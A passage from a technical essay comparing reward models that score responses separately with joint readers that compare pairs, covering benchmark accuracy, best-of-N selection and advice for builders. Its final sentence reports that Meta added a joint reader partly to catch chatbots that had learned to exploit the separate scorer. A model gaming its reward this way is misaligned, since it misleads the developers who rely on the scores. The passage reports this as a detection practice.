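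They then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the model's own successes and failures, labelled by automatic checks. Choosing captions with this head cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points compared with unselected captions. The earlier heads had given no such improvement. But the retrained head was only 61.5% accurate on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier heads. Some of the training labels came from the same measure of absent objects, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

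This is likely because the two tasks involve different comparisons. Benchmark pairs often contrast responses from different models, with errors that annotators selected. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates come from one model and may share the same weaknesses.

On language, Wang and colleagues found a closer link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness. They trained ten reward models and used each to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning. For all six qualities, the reward model's accuracy on MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate. But the ten reward models differed only in size and amount of training data, and increasing either could improve both measures. SparseRM gives a weaker hint in the other direction. The network on full hidden states had slightly higher preference accuracy on two of the three datasets, but chatbots trained on data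 filtered by SparseRM did better on all three, by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

A joint reader's higher benchmark accuracy may therefore not lead to better choices. Testing this would require giving both kinds of reader the same candidates and comparing their choices.

### Separate scores against joint reading

Nie and colleagues directly compared a separate scorer with a joint reader on language. They had three annotators judge each pair of chatbot responses from real conversations, then trained both models, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, on three versions of the labels. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where all three annotators agreed.

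| Training labels | Separate scores | Joint reader | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.86% | 72.87% | 2.0 points |
| All annotations | 70.59% | 72.08% | 1.5 points |
| One random annotation per pair | 70.96% | 72.50% | 1.5 points |

The joint reader also scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher on test pairs with a single annotator's label. Before this round of training, the two models' scores had been within 0.3 points of each other on both test sets.

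A lead in all six comparisons is better evidence than a lead in any one, though the six share much of their data. Nie and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not mention scoring test pairs in both orders. The order check matters because of the errors in Kirin's first version, but the order of the responses is unlikely to have raised scores much, since the two models' results are so close.

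Even if a model that reads both responses together reliably outperformed one that scores each separately, that would not show that preferences contain cycles. The joint model can check a detail in one response against the other, which may help it detect errors it would miss in either one alone. Comparing these two fine-tuned models also does not show how a base model stores preference.

The joint reader had a larger lead in *ReinDriveGen*, where it got 95% of test pairs right and a network that scored each image separately got 91%. Both used the same frozen image vectors. But Zhang, Fan and colleagues made the labels automatically, by generating each vehicle with guidance for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame and always counting the version with more guidance as better. The amount of guidance therefore reproduces every label as a single score, and the preferences cannot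 contain a cycle. The 4-point lead must come from how well the two networks learned.

The separate network was also handicapped because its scores could only range from 0 to 1. The largest possible gap between two images was therefore 1, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 73%, but the training objective kept favoring higher probabilities than that.

The researchers also used each network to train their video generator on five unusual driving scenes, and the vehicles looked better with the pair network. However, the pair network's reward was a win rate, the share of rivals that a candidate clearly beat, while the separate network's reward was its raw score. Developers can compute a win rate from separate scores too, so the improvement may come from using a win rate rather than from comparing candidates in pairs.

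In another comparison on images, using the MMRB2 benchmark, Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% when it read both responses and wrote a verdict, compared with 59.9% for the linear head on the same model. The 4.7-point difference combines several changes, because the judge read both responses and could write out its reasoning, while the head had learned only from altered captions.

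### What a builder can conclude now

For language, the best estimates suggest that scoring responses separately loses little accuracy. On frozen states, Kirin's pair reader led by 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4. In Meta's fine-tuned models, the lead was 1.5 to 2.0 points on pairs with agreed labels. A builder who scores responses separately can therefore expect to lose between zero and about two correct answers per hundred comparisons. The loss could be larger on data where the quality that decides the preference changes from pair to pair.

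Other choices can matter more. In Meta's tests, a reward model trained on data up to November 2024 got 61.9% of a December batch right, and adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy to 74.2%. Li and colleagues gained 5.8 points on the main categories of one image benchmark by reading an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Freezing the model can also lower accuracy. With the same 15,000 curated image pairs, a linear head on a frozen model scored 57.7% and a fully fine-tuned model scored 68.6%.

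A small head on a language model's hidden states is a reasonable first reward model when labels or computing power are scarce. I would train it on pairs of responses, compare several layers, and try both a linear head and a small nonlinear network. Before using it, I would check that it picks good responses from the chatbot it is meant to score. Using the same score threshold for every prompt needs a separate test against labels that rate each response on its own.

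A joint reader can then help with the close decisions. Scoring 16 candidates separately and then comparing the top four in pairs, in both orders, takes 28 runs, instead of the 240 needed to compare all 16 this way. Meta similarly used separate scores for reinforcement learning and added a joint reader when evaluating new models, partly to catch chatbots that had learned to exploit the separate scorer.
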